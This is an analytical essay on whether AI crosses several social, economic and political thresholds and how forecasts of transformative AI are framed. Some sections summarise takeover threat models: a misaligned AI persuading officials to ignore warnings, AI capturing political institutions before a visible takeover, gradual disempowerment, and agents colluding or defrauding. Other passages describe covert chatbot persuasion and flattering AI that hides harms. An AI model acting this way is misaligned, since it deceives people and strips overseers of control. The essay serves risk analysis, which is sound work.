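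When these committed members made up less than 25% of the group, only about 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25% to 27%, 72% to 100% of the others were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed member changed the outcome.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose whatever has worked best in their recent encounters. A simplified version shows why about a quarter is enough. Let *C* be the committed share of the group, *q* the share of all choices that use the new name, and *f*(*q*) the chance that the new name came up in most of a person's last 12 encounters, with a coin toss for ties. Then

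next *q* = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *f*(*q*)

This has the same form as Granovetter's equation for the riot. With *C* at 20%, *q* settles at about 21%, because hardly anyone meets the new name often enough to switch. With *C* at 25%, a few more people switch by chance, the rest then meet the new name more often, and *q* climbs to 100%. The tipping point in this version is about 24%.

The experiment was small, with only ten groups, and none had a committed minority between 21% and 25%. The participants also had no attachment to the names and had a financial reason to agree. Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't a universal figure, and cite estimates from 10% in some theoretical models to about 40% in work on gender norms. So although the experiment is good evidence that norms can tip, it doesn't reliably show how large a minority would be needed to tip a particular norm.

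The idea of a critical minority applies best where people gain by doing what others do. For example, whether it is rude to send a friend an AI-written message depends on what other people think. People can benefit from asking a chatbot about a rash whatever others think, so that habit could spread without a critical minority.

### Conventions among AI systems

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar game with AI agents instead of people. Most groups had 24 copies of one model. The agents chose letters as names, gained points for matching, and could see their last five encounters. They weren't told they were in a group, but every group settled on a shared name.

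Groups came to favour some names even when agents tested alone had no preference. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group already used. Groups running Meta's Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of two names without any committed agents.

The models are now old, the names were arbitrary letters, and no group mixed different models, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents and even weaker evidence about people. But the experiment shows that a company could miss how copies of a model behave as a group if it tests them one at a time.

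AI agents might also tip norms among people. A quarter of an online forum with 200 active members is 50 accounts, which one person could run cheaply with AI. Centola and colleagues raised a similar possibility about governments that plant commenters on social media. The accounts would shift norms only if people believed they were genuine members, or cared about fitting in with them anyway.

### The usual source of belief

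News publishers fear a loop in which readers accept a chatbot's summary and stop visiting the site it came from. The publisher then earns less and reports less, which gives readers even less reason to return. If this went far enough, people who wanted to go back would find that many newsrooms had closed.

Chatbots are still not a usual source of news for most people. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that the share of people using them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% called them their main source. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot about the elections. People also get information from AI without asking for it. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports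 that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes.

The evidence for the publishers' loop is mixed. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is more than four in ten of those who used chatbots for news, if they reported their behaviour accurately.

Trust might produce a second loop, in which using a chatbot builds trust and trust leads to more use. Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. But people who already trusted AI may have started first, in which case growth will slow once most of them have joined. Errors should also weaken the loop, since 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From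 AI Chatbots*).

### How persuasive is AI?

AI could also change people's beliefs through argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

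The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

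*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Debaters who had practised against AI tied with it only when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

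AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The approaches that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures, so studies of opinion are a poor guide to behaviour.

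All these participants had agreed to a conversation with a persuasive AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Over eight weeks this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 points.

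The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. They also became slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. A company less careful to avoid suspicion might persuade more people, but Velez and colleagues point out that it would also be easier to catch.

### Why a shift in opinion isn't a tipping point

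Opinion tips only if the people who change their minds cause others to change theirs. These experiments measured the effect on the person in the conversation and didn't follow their friends or neighbours.

The effects also fade. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, and 40% of the total shift in their views survives from each month to the next. The shift would level off at 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation, and would fade if the conversations stopped. A campaign would have to keep persuading people to maintain the change, and rival campaigns could use AI to push the other way.

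A temporary shift could still start a cascade if many people privately held a view and were waiting for a few others to voice it. Researchers could test this by persuading some members of a club or workplace and then measuring the opinions of the rest.

### Companions

Suppose a village club has 50 members and needs 40 to pay its rent. If 15 members quit to spend their evenings with AI companions, the club closes. The other 35 lose it too, and some may then turn to AI for company. As in the murky lake, there is hysteresis, because if the 15 later changed their minds, they would have to start a new club.

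In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. The evidence is weaker for a loop in which heavy use makes people lonelier and loneliness makes them use chatbots more. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that heavier chatbot users ended up lonelier and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

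Public opinion is mostly against AI companionship. More Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). In an Elon University poll, 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Disapproval may slow the spread of AI companions, but it may also lead people to hide that they have one. If they then discovered how many others were hiding one too, the disapproval could collapse quickly.

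### Authority in decisions

A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI system that is usually right will find the mistake hard to defend. Doctors therefore have a reason to defer even when they have doubts. The more they defer, the less practice they get and the less reliable their own judgement becomes, which gives them more reason to defer.

A 2025 study of four Polish clinics, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, gives some evidence of lost skill. After the clinics introduced AI that helps doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found such growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods it compared.

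Outside medicine, most of the evidence is self-reported. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of Americans who use language models think they are becoming too dependent on them for answers. Nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health information says the information is helpful, and some use chatbots to help diagnose themselves, according to Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026).

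Following good advice from AI becomes a social threshold only when people can no longer check the advice, or when anyone who rejects it has to justify doing so. Observers could look for hospitals, insurers and courts that require a written reason for overruling AI but not for agreeing with it.

People don't have to approve of AI to depend on it. Only 16% of Americans think it will benefit society, although about half use chatbots, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026), yet the youngest group is also the most likely to use chatbots for news. A student who dislikes AI may still use it because classmates do and the teacher compares their essays. All the students might prefer that nobody used it, but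 no student can make that happen alone.

### Moral standing

If most people came to believe that AI could suffer, society would change whether or not they were right. The belief could spread through AI companions. People who were fond of their companions might demand protection for them, companies might respond with AI that expresses feelings more openly, and this could convince more people. Legal protection would then be hard to withdraw, because many voters would think AI could be hurt.

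Some people already react strongly to apparent suffering in AI. In September 2026, a project called the AI Torture Chamber went viral. It strengthened an internal pattern associated with pain in a small model made by Alibaba, and the model produced sentences about drowning and being broken. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) reports that people demanded an end to the project. The sentences show that researchers can steer a model's words towards distress, which is very weak evidence that the model feels distress.

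On 8 October, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models, effective 12 November. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, explains that the rule covers only extreme cases. It exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic enforces the rule with a tool that lets Claude end a conversation.

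The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) points out that the policy doesn't explicitly mention "model welfare". SmarterArticles suggests that the ban might protect the model, the character of the person being cruel, or other people and the future models that will learn from how people treat today's. So the ban doesn't prove that Anthropic thinks Claude can suffer. In 2025, Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish estimated a 15% chance that Claude was conscious. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate for itself is 15% to 20%, but this adds little evidence because it learned to talk about consciousness from human writing and from its training at Anthropic. Even a 15% chance might justify a rule that barely inconveniences users.

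Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, says that AI isn't conscious and doesn't suffer. He has called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", TechSpot reported in December 2026 in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*. He argues that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters. This objection applies more strongly to some ways of training AI than to a rule about how users behave. Researchers could test his claim by training two models that are identical except that only one is taught that its welfare matters, then comparing how readily each accepts correction or shutdown.

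A dispute between two companies is weak evidence of what the public believes. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, about one in five American adults thought some AI was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Those answers predate today's models, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of current opinion.

### Dating a social change

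Surveys differ even on how many people use AI. In May 2026, 65% of American adults told Elon University that they had used a language model in the past week. A month later, the Pew Research Center reported that 49% used chatbots. That 16-point gap is as large as the growth Pew had measured over two years, and some of it may depend on what people count as a chatbot or a language model. The Reuters Institute found in June that use of chatbots for news wasn't rising in the United States, according to Press Gazette, but Haner reported in December that it had risen since 2025.

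Forecasts based on such figures vary even more. The worldwide share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in one year. If it keeps rising by 3 percentage points a year, it will reach half in about 2039. If it keeps growing by the same ratio, to about 14% the next year and so on, it will reach half around the end of 2030. One year of growth isn't enough to tell which is more likely.

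Even if we knew exactly when most people began using AI, that date wouldn't mark a tipping point, because people can abandon a popular tool. Dependence would be easier to see if AI became unavailable for a while. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a poor test because users could switch to another company's model. A school could run a better test by keeping AI out of some classes for a term and comparing those students' unaided work with that of students from before chatbots. If the students caught up within weeks, their dependence was still reversible. If they didn't, the school would know that they had crossed a threshold at some point in the preceding years, but not when.

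## Would crossing one threshold bring on the others, and in what order?

In 2026, a change in technology led to a change in politics within about two months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the US government restricted advanced AI in June. The economy as a whole barely reacted in that time.

Two thresholds are effectively one if the lag between them is shorter than the time people need to respond. Suppose AI took over its own research in March and transformed the economy by September. A law that took 18 months to come into effect, like most of the proposed SAFE AI Act, would be too late for both. If the lag were ten years, lawmakers could address research first and the economy later, so it would matter a lot which threshold came first.

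### How the domains affect one another

Estimates of how strongly technology affects the economy vary widely. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) adds 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to a person, to a standard model of the American economy. If their number doubled every year, output would soon roughly double every year too. RAND, a research organisation, estimated that annual growth would average 3.8 percentage points higher if AI could fully replace people than if it only assisted them, and it treats that figure as an upper bound.

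Part of the uncertainty is about physical work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. That would tie the economic threshold closely to the technological one, but it wouldn't solve the problem Lee raises of robots breaking after a few days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is studying the bottlenecks between superintelligence and its effects on the world.

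Wealth should affect politics, because richer AI companies can spend more on lobbying and campaigns, but the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 midterms. Job losses could lead to stricter regulation, but companies have attributed too few layoffs to AI to test this. Regulation could then slow research. The American controls of 2026 probably hurt sales more than research, because they mostly affected which models companies could release, and a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

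Beliefs can alter all these links, sometimes before the technology exists. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička (2026) applies this idea to AI in *Why do we need social singularity?*, where a "social singularity" is a sudden break in society that people cause by expecting a technological one. Investors are already pricing in economic value from AI that hasn't fully appeared in GDP, *Economic Outlook* notes, and their money pays for data centres that speed up AI development.

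Whether a loop through several domains runs away depends on the product of its links:

*g* = *a* × *b* × *c*

Here *a* is how much a unit of change in one domain changes the next, and *b* and *c* are the same measure for the other two links in the loop. As with the microphone, the loop runs away only if *g* is above 1. A single weak link can prevent that. For example, two links of 1.5 and one of 0.3 give a *g* of about 0.68.

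Links can also be negative. Suppose every 10 points of automation lead to regulation that lowers automation by 5 points, which makes *g* −0.5. An initial push of 10 points then settles at 10 / (1 + 0.5), or about 6.7. Crossing one threshold may therefore make another less likely, even when the two domains are closely linked.

### Three possible orders

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that people planning for AI have paid too little attention to which change comes first. Early changes affect who has power, what people think of AI and what tools they have when later ones arrive. The essay compares three hypothetical paths:

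| Path | What happens first | The world when AGI arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough starts rapid self-improvement | Much like today's, with the main institutions little changed |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents do larger and larger tasks, and many industries and most research speed up | Experienced with AI agents but politically strained, with many people out of work and perhaps new groups in power |
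| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Better informed and able to cooperate on a large scale, unless the AI misleads its users |

On the turbocharged path, research still needs people for some time, and the intelligence explosion comes later. On the epistemics path, AI works mostly in the background, as part of the platforms people already use. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested another early change: AI agents negotiating and making contracts for people. This would start in the economy, but if agents colluded or committed fraud without punishment, they could soon weaken the rule of law.

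Forethought lists several factors that affect the order. It depends on what each change requires technically, and on whether having the technology for one change means that the technology for another probably exists already. It also depends on money, attention, and political or social resistance. A technology may need years of refinement and adoption before it changes much, so the first technology invented may not be the first to have a large effect. Developers and funders could also influence the order by deliberately favouring one path.

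The essay warns against assuming the silent path. Existing AI seems close to being able to cause important changes, large technological jumps are rare, and people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. Forethought tentatively expects AI to change how people reason and make decisions before superintelligent agents arrive.

### Which path does 2026 resemble?

So far, 2026 looks most like the beginning of the silent path, although the change has been discussed publicly. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but American productivity was growing only slightly faster than its long-run average. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from summer 2026, Kokotajlo objected that AI companies were "automating their own jobs first". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits his team's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*,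 with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026.

Politics is the best evidence against this reading. On the silent path, AGI arrives before institutions have changed much, but AI had already become a prominent political issue by the end of 2026. Forethought associates this kind of politics with the turbocharged economy. But Washington's new controls are still easy to reverse, so it may be too early to say that American institutions have changed drastically.

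The economic evidence could also look different in a few years. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and *Economic Outlook* predicts that GDP will catch up with AI through several channels, at different speeds. If so, the turbocharged economy may have begun without yet showing up in the productivity figures. AI research could also speed up for a while and then stall, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion.

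There is less evidence that the epistemic threshold is coming first. Most Americans see AI summaries in their search results, which is the sort of background use Forethought describes, but very few call chatbots their main source of news. Stronger evidence would be governments or companies that clearly made better decisions because they used AI.

The order in 2026 was therefore roughly research, then politics, with the wider economy behind both. None of Forethought's paths follows quite that order, which is a reason to treat them as illustrations.

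### Losing control before growth accelerates

Forecasters often measured AI's arrival by economic growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, treated a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. In December 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth might be a dangerously late indicator, because the point of no return could come years before growth accelerated. He added that it could also come years after.

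Both events would result from advances in AI, but possibly from different abilities and after different delays. Let *t* be the year in which AI gains the necessary ability and *d* the delay before it has its effect. People lose control first if

*t*(control) + *d*(control) < *t*(growth) + *d*(growth)

Suppose AI becomes able to transform industry in 2030, but companies need eight years to build the factories and robots. Suppose also that AI becomes able to manipulate politics in 2033 and needs one year to do so. People would then lose control in 2034, four years before growth accelerates in 2038, even though the economic ability came first. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why both abilities would arrive at the same time and take equally long to have their effects.

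Kokotajlo described several ways in which this could happen:

- An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be worth it to a political faction. At $365 million a year, it couldn't replace workers who earn $60,000.
- An AI with bad goals might need only to persuade officials to keep ignoring the few people who warn about it. That is much easier than rebuilding the world's industries.
- Rival superpowers might hoard their best AI, so that it never reaches the market.
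- Causing a catastrophe might simply be easier than speeding up growth. In 2020, he thought dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, and none could accelerate the world economy.
- Research tools might improve so fast that a dangerous system arrives before companies have made much use of earlier ones.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thought that by then people elsewhere could no longer do much to prevent European domination. He also noted that Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth really picked up only around 1850.

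A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that European growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year, which would have meant roughly 4,000-fold growth if it had lasted from 5000 BC to AD 1000. Rough estimates of actual world growth over that period are nearer 50-fold. The commenter compared the run-up to 1700 to a modern economy that doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, so an observer would have had some warning.

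Kokotajlo replied that an observer might have dismissed the earlier growth as recovery from disasters, and that the point of no return had passed before 1700 anyway. But he accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. Another weakness is that the conquerors were people with armies and colonists, so their success provides little evidence about which abilities AI will gain first.

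Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. He argued that companies can develop AI products much faster than older kinds of product, so they could speed up the economy in the months or years before much better AI arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but unconvincing. In a later review of his own essay, he stood by its argument and added that most of the risk from AI came from scenarios in which people lost control before growth accelerated.

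In the "race" ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI researcher appears in September 2027, AI becomes superhuman at politics that November, and a new AI economy follows in 2028. AI takes over in 2030, but by 2029 it has captured political institutions so thoroughly that most people wouldn't resist. Economic growth therefore comes before the visible takeover, though perhaps not before the point of no return.

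Kokotajlo's argument is a very persuasive warning against waiting for economic growth. The Hugging Face attack supports it, because AI agents learned to break into another company's systems while AI was still a small part of the economy. The argument is less useful for predicting which event will come first, and Anthropic's rapid revenue growth supports Christiano's point about quick deployment. Kokotajlo's own group now uses AI companies' revenue in its forecasts, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). This is consistent with his argument, since one industry's revenue can rise long before world output does.

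### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence society through their votes and purchases, and through doing work that companies, governments and cultures depend on. If machines outcompete people in almost every role, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases may count for less too.

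The process would affect three systems:

- In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who decide what to produce and where to invest.
- In culture, AI creates much of what people read and watch and becomes their companion. Cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive in order to survive, and that constraint would weaken.
- In the state, AI does the work of officials and soldiers, and taxes no longer depend on human labour. Governments then have less reason to look after their citizens.

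David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, made the political argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated and empowered their people had stronger armies and economies.

If people lost influence in one area, they would be less able to defend it in others. Workers with no income would have less money for political campaigns or independent newspapers. A government that didn't need them would be less likely to tax AI on their behalf, and people whose culture approved of AI control would be less likely to object.

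Researchers disagree about where such a spiral would begin. Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but disastrous chain in which AGI concentrates the economy, then breaks democratic institutions and the social fabric, and finally causes human productivity to collapse. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern. In its account, bad values lead to bad politics and then to bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts culture further. It cites social media as a precedent, but researchers still dispute how much recommendation algorithms have changed elections.

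*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests why governments might not stop the process. Politicians would rush to help an industry that visibly collapsed, but people's slow loss of economic influence would get less attention and continue.

### Could one domain protect the others?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) argues that human wealth would be a strong defence against disempowerment. People could lose all their wages and still own the companies, chips and robots. AI could invest for them, and governments could tax anything AI itself earned. People with money would also decide which cultural products sold. People manipulated by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

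Davidson expects governments to be able to regulate companies, especially since only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Their leaders could ask truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and then cooperate to prevent it. He guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, if AI does what people intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend).

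His argument gives more reason to expect that humanity will keep its share of wealth than that most individuals will keep theirs. Someone who lives on wages and owns no stock could still lose everything, and Davidson agrees that power might end up with a small elite. That would cross a political threshold even if the elite were entirely human.

Defenders of the paper reply that the economic defence depends on the political one. If the state stops enforcing ownership, property is worth little, and people who can no longer work have nothing to fall back on. They also doubt that formal power guarantees real power, since much of British government still acts in the King's name though he decides almost none of it. But British kings lost their power partly through civil war and revolution, so they are a poor example of losing power without anyone noticing.

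Tyler Cowen makes a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He argues that an individual has always been helpless against a society united against them, but that societies rarely unite that way. He sees no reason to expect Chinese and American AI systems to collude against people, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is more likely. This argument works better against an AI conspiracy than against the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't require one. For example, a hundred companies could each replace their workers because competitors were doing the same. Cowen's point that many people may own cheap, capable AI is more relevant, since it could keep both wealth and influence widely spread.

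Others trust institutions. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that markets will keep encouraging innovation and that democracies can keep redistributing wealth and correcting their mistakes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes people, states, companies and AI as four actors that limit one another's power, with policy adjusting the balance.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers did the same in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters contested the use of AI in their 2023 strike. He thinks today's threatened workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. He also expects countries to diverge, and says the European Union might use its labour protections and social security to soften the shock.

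But Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and a strike works only while employers need the strikers. Most of the proposed defences share this weakness. One domain can restrain another while people still have money, votes that count or work that others need, so they would have to turn that influence into lasting rules before they lost it.

Davidson tried to describe the most plausible version of the paper's scenario. In it, about 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and hides the long-term harms, while those who refuse to use it fall behind. Davidson doubts that this could last, because millions of AIs would be researching how to make AI serve people properly, and they would probably either succeed or turn out to be badly misaligned. The outcome depends on technology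 as much as on politics or culture.

### How to tell whether thresholds are linked

Two thresholds can fall close together without one causing the other. Kokotajlo's growth and loss of control, for example, would both result from better AI. Comparisons between industries and countries would help to separate a link from a shared cause:

| Possible link | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- |
| Faster AI research speeds up the economy | Productivity rises first in the industries that use AI most, and sooner after each new generation of models |
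| AI wealth buys political influence | Rules loosen where AI companies spend most, even when voters oppose it |
| Job losses lead to regulation | Governments act first where AI has replaced the most workers |
| Regulation slows research | Progress slows inside the regulated companies as well as in their public releases |
| Beliefs change laws and investment | Laws or spending change after alarming or exciting news, even where AI has had little effect |

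If the thresholds are independent, these patterns should be weak or absent. A country's laws, for instance, would have little to do with how many jobs it had lost to AI.

The order of events can mislead us about what caused them, because people act on what they expect. A government might ban AI from certain jobs before anyone had lost work to it. The political change would then come before the economic change it was meant to prevent, and if the ban worked, the economic change might never come.

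Lags also need to be measured consistently, either in calendar time or in AI progress. Suppose AI research became ten times as fast, but legislatures still took 18 months to act. The calendar lag would be unchanged, but AI would make as much progress in that time as it had previously made in 15 years, so politics would fall much further behind technology without slowing down.

Social change may be the hardest to speed up. Kokotajlo said in 2026 that even if AI thought a hundred times as fast as people, social progress would depend on people thinking at their usual speed. He expected AI advisers to help them adapt faster than they do now, but nowhere near a hundred times as fast. If he is right, faster AI could bring the technological and economic thresholds closer together while the social threshold fell further behind both.

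## How should forecasts be made if there are several thresholds?

A date for transformative AI means little unless the forecaster names the event being dated. If technology advances quickly while society changes at its usual speed, one forecaster could give 2028 and another 2060, even if they disagree only about what to call transformative AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean when they discuss AI timelines: AI gains a particular ability, AI affects the physical world, AI takes over AI research, people pass the point of no return, AI visibly takes charge, or everyone dies.

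### Every task and every job

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

That 69-year gap is hard to defend. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts told participants to "think feasibility, not adoption". Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether participants really expected people to have AI that was better at everything and then not use it for generations. Perhaps participants thought of benchmarks when they read "every task" and of surgeons and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

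AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the two questions. The median expert then gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The wide range reflects the researchers' uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much of the spread came from the wording of the questions.

When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The 2023 answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI seems to have solved one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the researchers'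 median date was almost three decades too late for an event that is much easier to define than "every task", and their dates for full automation are now mainly of historical interest.

### Forecasts made in 2026

More recent forecasts come with more careful definitions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its dates every few months. Anyone can submit predictions to the website Metaculus, which combines them. The Metaculus figure for AGI comes from the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

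| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Made in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | One "weakly general" system passes a set of tests | April 2028 | Early 2026 |
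| Metaculus, in *AGI Timelines* | AGI, including some skill with robots | 2031 | February 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a top-10% professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

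The gap between a forecaster's dates for different events shows whether they expect one threshold or several. Lifland and colleagues date their two events close together because they expect automated research to lead quickly to everything else. Someone who expected data, robots or institutions to cause delays would leave years between them.

Definitions don't explain every difference in the table. The institute's AGI and Lifland's AI that automates white-collar work are fairly similar, yet their dates are about two decades apart. The institute's AGI has a cost limit and must be on sale, but it has to match only the top 10% of professionals, not the very best. Most of the gap in dates is probably a disagreement about AI. The panel also answered months before METR published its findings on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues call their most important new evidence.

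The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% × 50%), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

An exact definition lets people find out later which forecasters were right. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, predicts only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich grades his predictions every year and counts all the conditions in each one, but this one has none. Some people already think AGI has arrived, so they could call the prediction correct whatever happens. An exact definition won't make forecasters agree, though. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the panel's 2025 forecasts came from disagreement between experts, even though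 they answered the same questions.

### "Or" and "and"

Even a careful forecaster can unintentionally change the event being forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord joins his three examples of transformative AI with "or": AI could take over, make half of all people unemployable, or double the pace of technological progress. But his forecast is for AI that both could take over and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to 100 years.

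"Or" dates the first threshold to fall, and "and" dates the last. Suppose three thresholds each have a 50% chance of falling by 2038. If they are independent, then

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 87.5%

chance of all three = 0.5³ = 12.5%

If the three thresholds always come together, the chance of at least one and the chance of all three are both 50%. The truth is probably between that and independence. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would get about 69% for at least one and 31% for all three.

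The first and last thresholds can be crossed many years apart. Suppose there are three independent thresholds, each with a median date of 2038 and the same chance of being crossed in every year until it is. The median date is then about 2030 for the first crossing and 2053 for the last. Two forecasters who agreed about every threshold could publish dates 23 years apart if one forecast the first crossing and the other the last.

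Ord's forecast would probably change much less, because AI that could take over could probably also speed up research. He also calls his definition loose. But the wording matters to anyone who wants to know when a takeover first becomes possible. A takeover must become possible no later than the date when AI could take over *and* is doubling progress, so Ord's median for it should be 2038 or earlier.

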